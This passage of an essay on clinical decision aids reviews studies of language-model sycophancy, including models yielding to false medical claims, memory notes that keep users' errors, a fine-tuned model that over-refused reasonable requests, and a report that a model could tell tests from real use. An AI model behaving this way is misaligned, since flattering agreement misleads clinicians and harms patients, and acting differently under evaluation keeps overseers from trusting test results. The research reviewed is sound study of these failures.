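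The notes did more harm than the full conversation because they tended to keep what the user had claimed and leave out the correction. For example, if Dr Rao once told a chatbot that office workers rarely get tuberculosis, and it corrected her, its notes may contain only her claim. With Mem0, the rate on moral questions was 43.7 per cent when the chatbot had supported the user's view and 42.1 per cent when it had criticised that view, but 6.9 per cent if the user had accepted the criticism. Storing the chatbot's replies as well, or summarising the whole conversation, substantially reduced the problem.

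### Medical answers under pressure

The most dramatic medical result comes from old models. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked models to write advice that wrongly treated a drug's brand name and generic name as different drugs, such as an explanation of why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. The models could match the names almost perfectly, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama3-8B complied with 47.

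Chen and colleagues found two simple remedies. When they added a line to the prompt allowing refusal and a reminder to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 94 per cent of the requests and gave the right reason. They also trained GPT-4o mini on 300 examples of refusing such requests. Its refusals of similar requests about cancer drugs, which the training examples did not cover, rose from 12 to 100 per cent. The trained model was somewhat overcautious, complying with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests.

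Clinicians are more likely to suggest a wrong answer than to ask for something false, as these prompts did. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested how five models respond to false claims, using 500 medical questions and 1.2 million trials. The models were open-weight, so a hospital can run them on its own computers. When a user challenged a correct answer with a false claim, the models switched to the claim 7 per cent of the time. When the original question included the false claim, they endorsed it 2.5 per cent of the time. The odds of a switch were 2.62 times as high for users who claimed to be physicians as for laypeople, with raw rates of 9 and 5 per cent.

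Some deference to physicians is sensible, because they are more often right, but it makes an aid less useful for catching their mistakes. The models differed widely, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B switching in 21 per cent of trials with a supposed physician and GPT-OSS-120B in 0.5 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B also graded all the answers, including its own, but its grades agreed closely with human grades in a sample of 480.

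Invented evidence had opposite effects depending on when it appeared. Citing several fake sources in the original question raised the endorsement rate from 2.0 to 3.1 per cent. Citing them in a later challenge lowered the switching rate from 8.7 to 5.7 per cent, apparently because the models examined the evidence more closely. A doctor who challenges an answer by insisting may therefore be more likely to change it than one who gives a bad reason.

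In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates with more persistent users. They gave nine models 1,391 written cases, and each model listed the five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then argued for a wrong diagnosis over three turns without reporting any new symptoms. The models moved the patient's diagnosis to the top of the list in 23.2 per cent of all conversations, and in 32.1 per cent of those where it was a plausible alternative. Gemma-3-27B adopted the patient's diagnosis half the time even when the disease was invented.

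The two commercial models did best. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a plausible wrong diagnosis in 10.7 per cent of conversations and an invented one in none, while GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 15.7 and 2.8 per cent. But GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5 per cent of the conversations about a plausible alternative, usually to something the patient had not suggested. Simply expressing doubt changed the models' leading diagnosis more often than most of the arguments for a particular disease did. A test that looks only for agreement with the user would miss most of this instability. (Many of the cases were very hard, so some of the abandoned diagnoses were presumably wrong to begin with.)

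Users can influence a model's answers without arguing with it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 clinicians a version of GPT-4 that was instructed to analyse each case independently. Some clinicians saw its analysis before forming their own, and others pasted in their own diagnoses along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared on the AI's list 48 per cent of the time when the clinician had pasted them in, and 3 per cent of the time when the clinician had not. Nearly all the clinicians reported that the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their diagnoses.

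The AI still helped. Clinicians who consulted it second scored 82 per cent, compared with 75 per cent with conventional resources, so it did more than repeat their views. Those who saw its analysis first scored 85 per cent, which was not significantly different from 82. But a clinician who pasted in her diagnoses and got them back should assume that much of the agreement came from the AI repeating her input.

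Emotional framing is closer to a difference in values. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* compares answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on 67 cases of unruptured brain aneurysm, where experts often find the choice between treating and waiting finely balanced. The patient's persona and emotional tone varied while the case stayed the same. The models' advice changed in different ways, and no framing consistently brought it closer to the experts' recommendations. When the patient was anxious about treatment, Claude hedged in 19.4 per cent of cases but did not switch to another kind of treatment. A patient's fears may be a good reason to change a recommendation, so these changes do not show that a model has changed the facts.

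### What agreeable answers do to users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to repair a conflict. According to the 2025 preprint, participants also trusted the sycophantic model more than a less agreeable one and were more inclined to use it again. The sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict, which may partly explain why participants were less willing to repair it. An aid that agreed with Dr Anwar could similarly do harm by leaving out the patient's brother, even if everything it stated was true.

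*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people and four models. Agreeable chatbots made people more extreme in their attitudes and more overconfident. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* quotes the researchers' warning about people's "preference for and blindness to sycophantic AI". If users cannot tell when a model is flattering them, asking doctors whether their decision aid seems biased will reveal little.

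These experiments don't show whether an ordinary chatbot is worse than no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that the conflict experiments compared a sycophantic model with one made to be the opposite, and that Rathje and colleagues found no effect on political attitudes from standard models. In their own experiment, 1,500 people each made ten decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an AI, and others decided without one.

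The AI was clearly sycophantic, as it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that opposed it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using it. They also became more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations, on questions with a right answer. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the AI to be more sycophantic, the gap between supporting and opposing arguments doubled and the convergence weakened, but people still did not end up further apart than those without an AI. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the results, 82 per cent expected the ordinary AI to push people apart.

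Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the facts and counterarguments that come with it. Their study is the best evidence that a mildly sycophantic adviser can help with a decision. The finding may not apply to an aid that shares its user's values, because the AI in the study had no history with its users, who had only just formed their leanings. A doctor who knows that her aid shares her values may also see less need to discount its agreement.

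### How far the problem has shrunk

By late 2026 the crudest failures had become rare in the best models tested. GPT-4o explained why a drug was safer than itself, while Claude Sonnet 5 never treated an invented disease as real. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but its answers were slightly more often too discouraging or moralising. It also found that the model could largely distinguish tests from real use, though this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. Results from obvious tests may therefore be somewhat too favourable.

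The Russian news report *AI Models No Longer Invent References but Flatter More and More* (Gubailovsky, 2026) describes a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Nearly half of the weaknesses disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but three got worse, including the tendency to agree with the user. Conlon and Schwardmann, by contrast, sent the same opening messages to 102 models and found no upward trend in this tendency. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports a November study by UNESCO and University College London in which users could quickly talk popular models out of established climate facts.

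These findings conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Flattery, bias in the choice of arguments and giving in to pressure don't necessarily increase or decrease together. For medical facts, the remaining problem seems to be plausible mistakes, which even the two commercial models accepted in roughly one in ten to one in six conversations when the user persisted. Doctors are also most likely to make this kind of mistake. A hospital that runs an open-weight model to protect patients' privacy may be using a weaker model, so it should rely more on its own tests than on a developer's figures for another model.

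### A test that separates facts from weights

Manoranjan and colleagues kept the case fixed and varied what the patient believed. An institution could adapt their method by varying only what the user values. For each case, the tester asks the aid for the probability of disease, the likely benefits and harms of treatment, the evidence on each side with its sources, and a recommendation. The tester repeats this in fresh sessions with no profile, with Dr Sen's ratio and with Dr Anwar's. The aid's factual answers should stay the same, and the recommendation should change when the probability falls between the two doctors' thresholds.

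The man with the cough shows why the recommendation alone is not enough. Suppose two aids give these answers:

| Profile | Aid that changes only the weights | Aid that also changes the facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 35% |
| Dr Sen (treat above 25%) | 35%, treat | 48%, treat |
| Dr Anwar (treat above 50%) | 35%, wait | 22%, wait |

Both aids give each doctor the right advice for this patient, but the second counts their values twice, once in the threshold and once in the probability. If it shifts the odds by the same factor for every patient, and Dr Anwar's next patient has a probability of 60 per cent, it will show her 44 per cent. It will then recommend waiting, although by her own weights she should treat. In effect, her threshold has risen from 50 per cent to 66 and Dr Sen's has fallen from 25 to 16, and neither doctor chose her new threshold or could discover it from her own screen.

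A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so the tester needs to run each case several times. If the estimates for a case typically vary by about five percentage points, 20 runs with each profile should reveal a shift of three or four points. It is best to record whether each shift favours the user's usual inclination, because shifts in opposite directions would cancel out in a simple average.

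The aid could also print the same probability for everyone but recommend as if it were using a different one. To detect this, the tester can run cases with probabilities from low to high and find the probability at which the recommendation changes for each profile. With Dr Sen's profile, it should change at about 25 per cent. If it changes at 40 per cent, something other than her ratio is affecting the advice. If it changes at the same point for every profile, the aid is ignoring the doctors' values.

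Checking the evidence takes more judgement. A doctor who worries about side effects may reasonably get a longer account of them. But the answer should give every doctor the same figure for the risk of liver damage, from an equally good source, and should include every finding that bears on the diagnosis. Clinicians who don't know which profile produced which answer could mark any omissions.

A few more runs would help to explain a failure. The tester could use a profile of similar length with nothing relevant in it, since Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable with unrelated context. Another run could add a mistaken belief, such as Dr Rao's about office workers, or use the notes stored in the aid's memory. The tester should also check that the aid answers correctly without any profile or pressure, because *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) finds that models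 with similar sycophancy rates can fail for different reasons, some mainly because they lack the knowledge and others because they abandon it.

An aid could pass all of this by never changing its estimates, so the last run should add a real fact, such as the brother's tuberculosis, and check that the probability rises no matter which doctor is asking.

If an aid fails, the developer can rebuild it like Dr Anwar's, so that the model never sees the user's profile. The doctor can still influence the estimate through her question. The aid should therefore have her enter the patient's findings first, and her own diagnosis only after the model has produced its estimate.

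## Aids that show the case against a recommendation

An aid can keep the facts separate from its user's values and still leave her overconfident. Dr Anwar may see a 35 per cent probability of tuberculosis, remember that she thought of bronchitis first, and look no further. Urging her to be objective probably wouldn't change much. In two experiments, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, found that getting people to consider the opposite possibility corrected their bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. One experiment examined how people judge new evidence on social issues, and the other how people test their impressions of someone's personality. Biased people presumably think they are already being fair, so telling them to be fair gives them nothing new to do.

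Lord and colleagues sometimes asked people outright to consider the opposite possibility and sometimes used materials that made it more noticeable. A decision aid can ask Dr Anwar what she would expect to see if the man did have tuberculosis, and can also list the findings that fit tuberculosis beside those that fit bronchitis.

Later tests support the idea but suggest that the effect can be small. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found that a suggested figure influenced experts less once they had listed arguments against it. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, considering the opposite lowered people's inflated ratings of a supplier's costs from 6.21 to 5.75 on average, and their stated likelihood of using the supplier again from 74 to 68 per cent. It did not significantly change their ratings of the supplier's service,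 and the result for costs would have narrowly missed significance on a two-sided test.

Either the user or the aid can supply the opposing arguments. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* compares asking people to write at least three of their own with giving them three to consider. Giving them the arguments suits a decision aid better, because a busy doctor who has to think of objections to her own diagnosis may settle for weak ones.

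### Recording a judgement before seeing the advice

The simplest design changes only when the doctor sees the aid's recommendation. She examines the case and records her diagnosis, then sees the recommendation and can revise her answer. This should prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees.

*If I Had All the Time in the World* (Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of this design by Fogliato and colleagues with 19 radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional reading of each X-ray before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI than those who saw its reading straight away. They also found the AI less helpful, though they took no longer. Less agreement is an improvement only when the AI is wrong. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), on explainable AI, notes that experts who judge first make less use of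 advice even when it is more accurate than they are. In the GPT-4 trial by Everett and colleagues, whether clinicians judged before or after seeing the AI's opinion made no significant difference to their scores.

Judging a case before seeing the aid's recommendation protects a doctor against automation bias, but it may strengthen confirmation bias. The caseworkers in Douglas County made a decision before they looked at the risk score, and then hardly ever changed their decision. A doctor who has just typed "bronchitis" has a diagnosis to defend, and an aid that shares her values will often give a recommendation that fits it.

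The design works better if Dr Rao records a probability as well as a decision. She and the aid that learned from her records would both recommend that an office worker wait, but comparing her estimate of 7 per cent with the aid's 18 per cent would reveal a disagreement about the facts.

*Value-based Fast and Slow AI Nudging* (Ganapini, Fabiano and colleagues, 2023) proposes varying whether the aid shows its advice before or after the user decides. The aid would show its advice first only when it was highly confident and had a better record than the user on similar cases. Otherwise the user would decide first, and then either see the advice automatically or choose whether to see it. Making the advice optional preserves the user's independence, but a doctor who is confident in a wrong decision has the least reason to ask for it.

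### Evidence in place of a recommendation

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes an approach called evaluative AI, in which the user picks a hypothesis and the aid shows the evidence for and against it, usually without recommending anything. In the paper's example, a doctor is examining a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions, and the aid highlights the three most likely. When she selects basal cell carcinoma, she sees that the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back support it, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then do the same for melanoma. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes working software of this kind for images of skin lesions.

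The design should prevent fixation, in which a person looks only for evidence that supports one answer. In a study by Rudolph that Miller cites, trainee anaesthetists who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who quickly formed an idea and then looked for evidence against it. Evaluative AI therefore lets Dr Anwar start from bronchitis, provided she also looks at evidence that doesn't fit.

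Le and colleagues used a standard measure of how strongly each finding supports a hypothesis:

weight of evidence = log [P(finding | hypothesis true) / P(finding | hypothesis false)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose a certain shadow on an X-ray is four times as common in patients with tuberculosis as in others, and a clear sputum test is half as common. With natural logarithms, their weights are 1.39 and −0.69. These add up to 0.69, so together the findings double the odds of tuberculosis. The sum is correct only if the findings are independent within each group of patients, because otherwise the aid counts some evidence twice.

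To test the design, Le and colleagues asked 302 members of the public whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about six of them. Participants divided 100 points among the three prices to show how likely they thought each was. The Brier score in the table measures the error in these estimates, so a lower score is better.

| What participants saw | Followed wrong model | Rejected right model | Brier score | Average time |
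|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 74% | 18% | 0.29 | 17.9 min |
| Evidence for the model's answer, with the answer hidden | 54% | 41% | 0.30 | 18.6 min |
| Evidence for and against all three prices | 53% | 24% | 0.27 | 18.1 min |

(The last two groups could not see the model's answer, so the table shows how often they happened to agree or disagree with it.) Showing the evidence on every option gave the best estimates and took no longer. Showing only the evidence for the model's answer, without the answer itself, worked badly, apparently because people couldn't tell what the evidence supported.

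In a smaller follow-up where participants explained their choices, the evidence on one house pointed clearly to a medium price. Everyone who saw the evidence on all three options chose medium, but the price was high. A doctor could be misled in the same way if her aid had learned from records that lacked cases of tuberculosis in office workers, because the aid would draw its evidence for and against each diagnosis from the same records.

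*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) examines how much evidence people require before they accept an answer. In the study, 290 people in Britain judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no help. The others used an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, and saw either a recommendation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with a tool for exploring other interpretations, or the evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw only the evidence were slowest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw a recommendation alone.

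The evidence people required did differ. Benk and Miller measured it with the criterion from signal detection theory:

c = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of real themes that a person accepts, the false alarm rate is the share of false ones, and Z converts each rate to a position on the normal curve. A lower c means the person accepts themes on weaker evidence. Compared with people who had no help, c was 0.19 lower with a bare recommendation, 0.34 lower with an explained one and 0.21 lower with the tool for exploring alternatives. It was 0.09 lower with the evidence alone, but that difference was not statistically significant. Offering people alternatives therefore did not cancel the effect of showing them a recommendation.

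For example, a participant who is moderately good at telling real themes from false ones (a sensitivity of 1 on the theory's scale) would accept 25 per cent of real themes and 5 per cent of false ones at the analysis's baseline criterion of 1.16. If her criterion fell to 0.82, she would accept 37 per cent of real themes and 9 per cent of false ones. Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias, but whether it is a bad one depends on whether missing a real theme matters more than accepting a false one. People without help were very cautious, and some may have been too cautious.

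Either way, the result is a problem for a value-matched aid. Dr Anwar has chosen a treatment threshold of 50 per cent, but the way her aid presents its advice might lead her to act on a different one. Benk and Miller also conclude that expertise does not protect against this, but their "experts" were members of the public who knew more about such puzzles, so doctors may respond differently.

Users must also be able to challenge the evidence an aid lists. If the aid counts weight loss as evidence for tuberculosis, but Dr Anwar knows that the man has been dieting, she should be able to remove that item and see the effect. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes building such aids on computational argumentation, a family of methods for representing arguments and the conflicts between them, so that users can contest what the aid shows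 them. The article does not test an aid.

### Explanations for the opposite answer

An aid can also keep its recommendation and add a case against it. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) tested this with 178 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The main model gave its answer and highlighted the words that supported it. One group then read that another model disagreed, and saw the words that supported the opposite answer. The aim was to stop people from accepting an answer just because it came with reasons.

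People who saw both explanations followed the main model's wrong answers significantly less often than people who saw only the supporting one. The extra reading alone does not explain this, because another group saw the words for and against from the main model and followed its mistakes more often than the group that saw both explanations. People seem to have taken the case against more seriously when it came with a different conclusion. However, accuracy did not change significantly in the group that saw both explanations, and that group trusted the AI least.

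The choice of reviews favoured the dissenting model. Reingold and colleagues picked 20 reviews on which the two models disagreed, and the main model was wrong about eight of them, so the dissenting explanation supported the right answer 40 per cent of the time. The main model was right about 87 per cent of reviews in general, so the dissenting explanation could be right much less often in ordinary use.

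Some designers of medical aids drop the main recommendation. In what they call a judicial design, the doctor sees two opposed recommendations with the reasons for each, and decides between them as a judge does after hearing both sides. For the man with the cough, half the screen would show the case for treatment and half the case for waiting. Dr Anwar could not defer to the aid, because it would recommend both. She could still read only the half she agreed with and find better reasons for what she already thought, so the design protects better against automation bias than against confirmation bias. Doctors have tried it on X-rays of the spine, but only in small studies.

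Other aids start from the user's own answer. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compares a design that lists points for and against every option with one that lists only the points against the user's preferred option. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) uses a second model to predict what the user will choose. The aid then explains why its recommendation is better than that choice, mentioning only the points on which the two differ.

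An aid could use a personal profile to challenge its user's judgement. If it had learned Dr Rao's habits, it could predict that she will underrate tuberculosis in an office worker, and show her the findings that count against waiting. It would need evidence other than her records, such as later test results, to establish that her habit is a mistake. Without that evidence, it could just as easily steer her away from her good habits.

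### Pauses and questions

A pause gives the user time to reconsider an answer she has already seen, or to form one before she sees it. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, use a simple model of biased judgement that helps to show what a pause can do:

final odds = (evidence ratio)^α × (advice ratio)^β × (prior odds)^γ

Each ratio measures how strongly something should shift the odds, and an unbiased person's three exponents all equal 1. If advice should double the odds, a person with a β of 2 quadruples them, which is anchoring on the aid. If her prior odds are 1 to 3, a γ of 2 makes her treat them as 1 to 9, which is confirmation bias.

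Rastogi and colleagues found that online workers moved further away from an AI's answer when they had more time. They then gave people more time on cases where the AI was less confident. Overall performance was about the same as with other ways of dividing the time, but people were better at departing from the AI's answer when it was both unsure and wrong. In the model, the extra time reduced β. Nothing suggests that it reduces γ, and a doctor who wants to keep her diagnosis can spend thirty seconds thinking of more reasons for it. If she is wrong and a matched aid agrees with her, trusting the aid less would still leave her with her own mistake.

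Miller summarises experiments by Buçinca and colleagues on cognitive forcing, which means designs that make people think before they accept advice. These designs made users decide first, wait 30 seconds, or ask to see the advice. People followed wrong advice slightly less often, but their performance did not improve significantly, and they liked these designs least. But when Miller asked an audience of over 100 to choose between a friend who recommends an answer and one who only gives feedback on theirs, all but three preferred the second. People may like the idea of such an adviser more than they like using one.

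An aid that makes its user pause can also ask a question to direct their thinking. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke (2022), in *AI in the hands of imperfect users*, suggest brief questions or a checklist for an aid that predicts whether a patient will survive a year after a procedure. They cite an experiment in which an interface prompted reflection by asking people for their own opinions and why someone might hold a different one. For Dr Anwar, "Has anyone in the household had tuberculosis?" would be more useful than "Are you sure?", because the answer could change the probability.

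### What ophthalmologists thought

Bach and colleagues asked doctors at Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark about several of these measures. The doctors check images of diabetic patients' retinas for damage, and an AI labels each image green, yellow or red according to how many lesions it detects. Observation and interviews showed that the doctors looked less closely when all of a patient's images were green, spending about 5 seconds on each instead of 15. One doctor recalled a large tumour in an image the AI had labelled green. The AI detected only two signs of diabetic damage, so it could not flag tumours.

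The researchers then showed six ophthalmologists a prototype that combined three measures. The doctor first assessed the images without labels. If she reported an abnormality, she had to write down her reasons. If she found nothing and the AI had found something, she saw the AI's finding and could look again.

Three of the six firmly believed that the measures would make diagnoses more accurate but slower. The other three did not think their diagnoses could get any more accurate. One thought this would be the ideal way to work if time were unlimited, but said that efficiency mattered most. Another said "no thanks" to writing down reasons, because it would slow the whole process down. Those who used the labels to get through normal cases quickly were bothered by having them hidden.

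Most of the doctors thought seeing a contrary finding would be the most useful of the three measures, because tired people miss things. But some felt the software was checking up on them, and one compared it to "the janitor that comes in and lectures the executive". He would accept correction from an AI as capable as he was. All six doctors thought the measures could help train less experienced colleagues.

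These are opinions about a prototype, and the study did not measure accuracy. The design also does not prompt a second look for a disease that both the doctor and the AI have missed. If both found nothing, the screen displayed a message saying so, and the doctor did not have to reconsider. Bach and colleagues included this message because doctors found agreement comforting. The problem is greater for a matched aid, which is more likely than an ordinary one to miss what its user misses.

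Bach and colleagues recommend using such measures periodically. One doctor liked the idea of an occasional prompt during hours of screening to start thinking for himself again. A hospital could randomly choose a few cases in which the doctor and the aid agree, and ask for the strongest finding against their answer. That would take little time and would test cases of agreement, which the prototype did not challenge.

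### When the first answer was right

The most serious objection to all these designs is that seeing an opposing case can lead people to abandon correct answers. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* gives two possible reasons why considering the opposite works. People may split the difference between two possibilities, or they may become less certain and move towards the middle. Neither requires them to work out which side is right. A doctor who correctly thinks a patient has an 80 per cent chance of tuberculosis could be drawn to 60 per cent as easily as a doctor whose estimate of 80 is wrong.

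The hotel experiment shows the trade-off indirectly. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected the main model's wrong answer was right. If the dissenting explanations made people follow its mistakes 15 percentage points less often, they would have gained 1.2 correct answers over the eight reviews it got wrong. For total accuracy to stay exactly the same, they would have had to lose 1.2 correct answers on the 12 reviews it got right, by rejecting its advice 10 percentage points more often. Reingold and colleagues correctly argue that accuracy would have fallen if people had only become more likely to reject right advice, but an unchanged score still means that the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

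Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the aid is wrong. In the house-price experiment, showing evidence on every option instead of a recommendation cut agreement with the model's mistakes by 20.6 percentage points and raised disagreement with its correct answers by 6.6. That was worthwhile when the model was wrong half the time. If the rates stayed the same but the model were wrong in only 10 cases out of 100, people would avoid about two of its mistakes and reject about six more of its correct answers. The two effects balance when the model is wrong about 24 per cent of the time, and even that assumes that everyone who avoids a wrong answer finds the right one. The AI in the lung pathology trial was wrong in about 2 per cent of cases. People may rely more on a model they know to be accurate, so the rates would probably change, but a hospital shouldn't assume that a design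 that helped with a poor model will help with a good one.

One-sided opposition can also replace one bias with another. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, participants made judgements involving men and women, first alone and then with simulated AI recommendations. Some saw recommendations that always reinforced gender stereotypes, and others saw ones that always opposed them. Each group moved towards the bias in its recommendations, and a second experiment with about 96 people per group confirmed the result. Recommendations that opposed the stereotype did not make people more careful. An aid that always pressed Dr Rao to treat office workers might lead her to treat too many of them.

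The complaint that people ignore opposing evidence has weaker support. Miller cites several experiments in which most participants did not engage with an AI's explanations. But in *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment with 208 people, 64 per cent opened both of the available documents for every claim, and only three people opened neither. These documents gave evidence about the claim itself, which may interest people more than an explanation of how the AI reached its answer. Busy clinicians may still open fewer documents.

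Whether people dislike opposing evidence seems to depend on how it is presented. In *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026), five psychologists who reviewed an aid's advice on up to 150 cases each rated its contradictory evidence 4.9 out of 5 for usefulness. They were reviewing case descriptions and did not have patients waiting. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested support for medical emergencies, where clinicians have very little time. The clinicians ranked a display of information as more effective than no support, with or without a recommendation, but they significantly preferred only the version with a recommendation to no support. One said, "Mostly [the recommendation] was confirming what I planned already." Several said that a recommendation that differed from their first decision had made them reflect, so an ordinary aid can provide the opposing case if it disagrees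 with its user often enough.

### Opposing facts and opposing values

An aid that shares its user's values makes fewer recommendations the user disagrees with, so its designers have to decide what an opposing case should contain. The case can present facts that might change the decision under the user's current values, or show what decision would follow from different values given the same facts.

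For the man with the cough, a 35 per cent probability is odds of 0.54. Dr Anwar treats when the odds exceed 1, so any finding that multiplied them by at least 1.86 would change the decision. If a recent case in the household doubled the odds, the probability would rise to 52 per cent, and by her own weights she should treat. An aid that searched for missing information of this kind would prompt her to ask about the family, and she would learn about the brother. The aid would still use the ratio she set, so she could not dismiss the question as a colleague's more aggressive approach to treatment.

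The aid could instead show her that anyone who thinks a missed case is more than 1.86 times as bad as a needless treatment would treat this man. (The factor is the same because multiplying the odds has the same effect in the threshold rule as multiplying the weight on a missed case.) This is useful, particularly if the patient's own priorities differ from hers. But she can accept that Dr Sen would treat him, keep her own ratio, and never find out about the brother. To address a bias that causes an error about the patient, the aid has to show her opposing facts rather than opposing values.

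When the error is in the ratio, an aid can show all the facts correctly and still make the wrong recommendation. The aid that learned from Dr Rao's records has the right probability for the office worker, 18 per cent, but the wrong ratio, 1:3, so it recommends waiting. It would do better to show her that the ratio she applies to her other patients, 1:9, leads to treatment. Similarly, if Dr Anwar raises the weight on side effects until the aid stops recommending treatment, the aid could show what it would have recommended with the ratio she used last week. In both cases the comparison uses the doctor's own ratio, so she has to explain why this patient is different. She would feel less pressure to do so if the ratio were a stranger's. Miller acknowledges that evaluative AI, as he describes it, does not help to determine anyone's values, so designers would have to add this comparison.

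If the aid presents both factual objections and objections based on different values, it should keep them apart on the screen. A doctor who sees "the household may have been exposed" mixed in with "some doctors worry more about missed cases" can treat the whole list as a matter of preference.

The aid should not produce an equally forceful objection for every patient, either. Reingold and colleagues showed how easily software can do this. They retrained a model on a small set of reviews, adding the review in question with the opposite label. With this method, they could get a dissenting answer for 91 per cent of reviews from a model that was still 84 per cent accurate. An objection that would have appeared whether or not the user was wrong gives her no reason to think she is. The strength of the evidence behind the objection can inform her, so the aid should show it.

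An aid could also use the factor of 1.86 to decide when to interrupt a busy doctor. If the man's probability of tuberculosis had been 2 per cent, the evidence would have had to multiply the odds by 49 to bring him to Dr Anwar's threshold. A question about his family would rarely have changed her decision then, whereas at 35 per cent one answer could. An aid that asked only when a plausible missing fact could reverse the decision would take up little of her time on easy cases, but it would still rely on the estimate of 2 per cent being correct.

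## Adding a second adviser that disagrees

An aid that wrongly estimates the chance of tuberculosis at 2 per cent cannot find its own mistake. A second adviser might find it, whether it is a colleague, another model or a program instructed to object. The second adviser can help only if it makes mistakes in different cases from the first, and if the user takes its objections seriously.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

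Organisations had people act as dissenting advisers long before they had software to do it. A devil's advocate is a group member whose job is to argue against whatever the group favours. In dialectical inquiry, someone builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions and the group debates both plans. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, conclude from earlier research that groups perform better with either technique than with unopposed expert advice. A doctor with a single decision aid is in much the same position as a group that hears only the expert.

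Sincere dissent seems to work even better. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that people came up with more and better solutions when a minority really held the opposing view than with any of three kinds of devil's advocate. In one of the three, the group knew that the advocate agreed with the position she had to argue. Her belief was evidently not enough to match the effect of the sincere minority, and the assigned role itself may have weakened her influence.

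Sincere dissent can affect people differently from a devil's advocate's objections even when the arguments are the same. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment on a compensation case in which researchers scripted everything the participants read. All participants saw identical arguments, but some believed that the dissenter wanted higher compensation, and others believed that the experimenter had asked for the objection. According to Nemeth and colleagues, an earlier study found that a devil's advocate mainly led people to reinforce the view they started with. Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* gives Nemeth's explanation that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

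*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) found a similar pattern among 201 employees and managers working in groups of three. Some groups agreed from the start, others were split, and some of each kind had a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found that groups were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing option when they had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate.

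### What sincerity could mean for a model

This distinction matters even if a model has no beliefs, because we can still ask whether it would have objected if the user had been right. A program instructed to object would do so either way. But if a model reads the case without seeing the doctor's diagnosis and reaches a different one, it disagrees because of something in the case.

Disagreement from an independent aid lowered Dr Anwar's confidence from 70 per cent to 37, but an objection from a program that objects to everything should leave it at 70 until she has read the reasons. The people in the compensation experiment may have been responding partly to this difference, since an argument counts for more if somebody who has considered the case finds it convincing.

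By this standard, advice from an aid with different values can be sincere dissent. Dr Sen's aid would advise against waiting at 35 per cent but accept it at 20. But it differs from Dr Anwar only on her ratio. To have the facts challenged, Dr Anwar needs a different model, different data or a person who has noticed something else.

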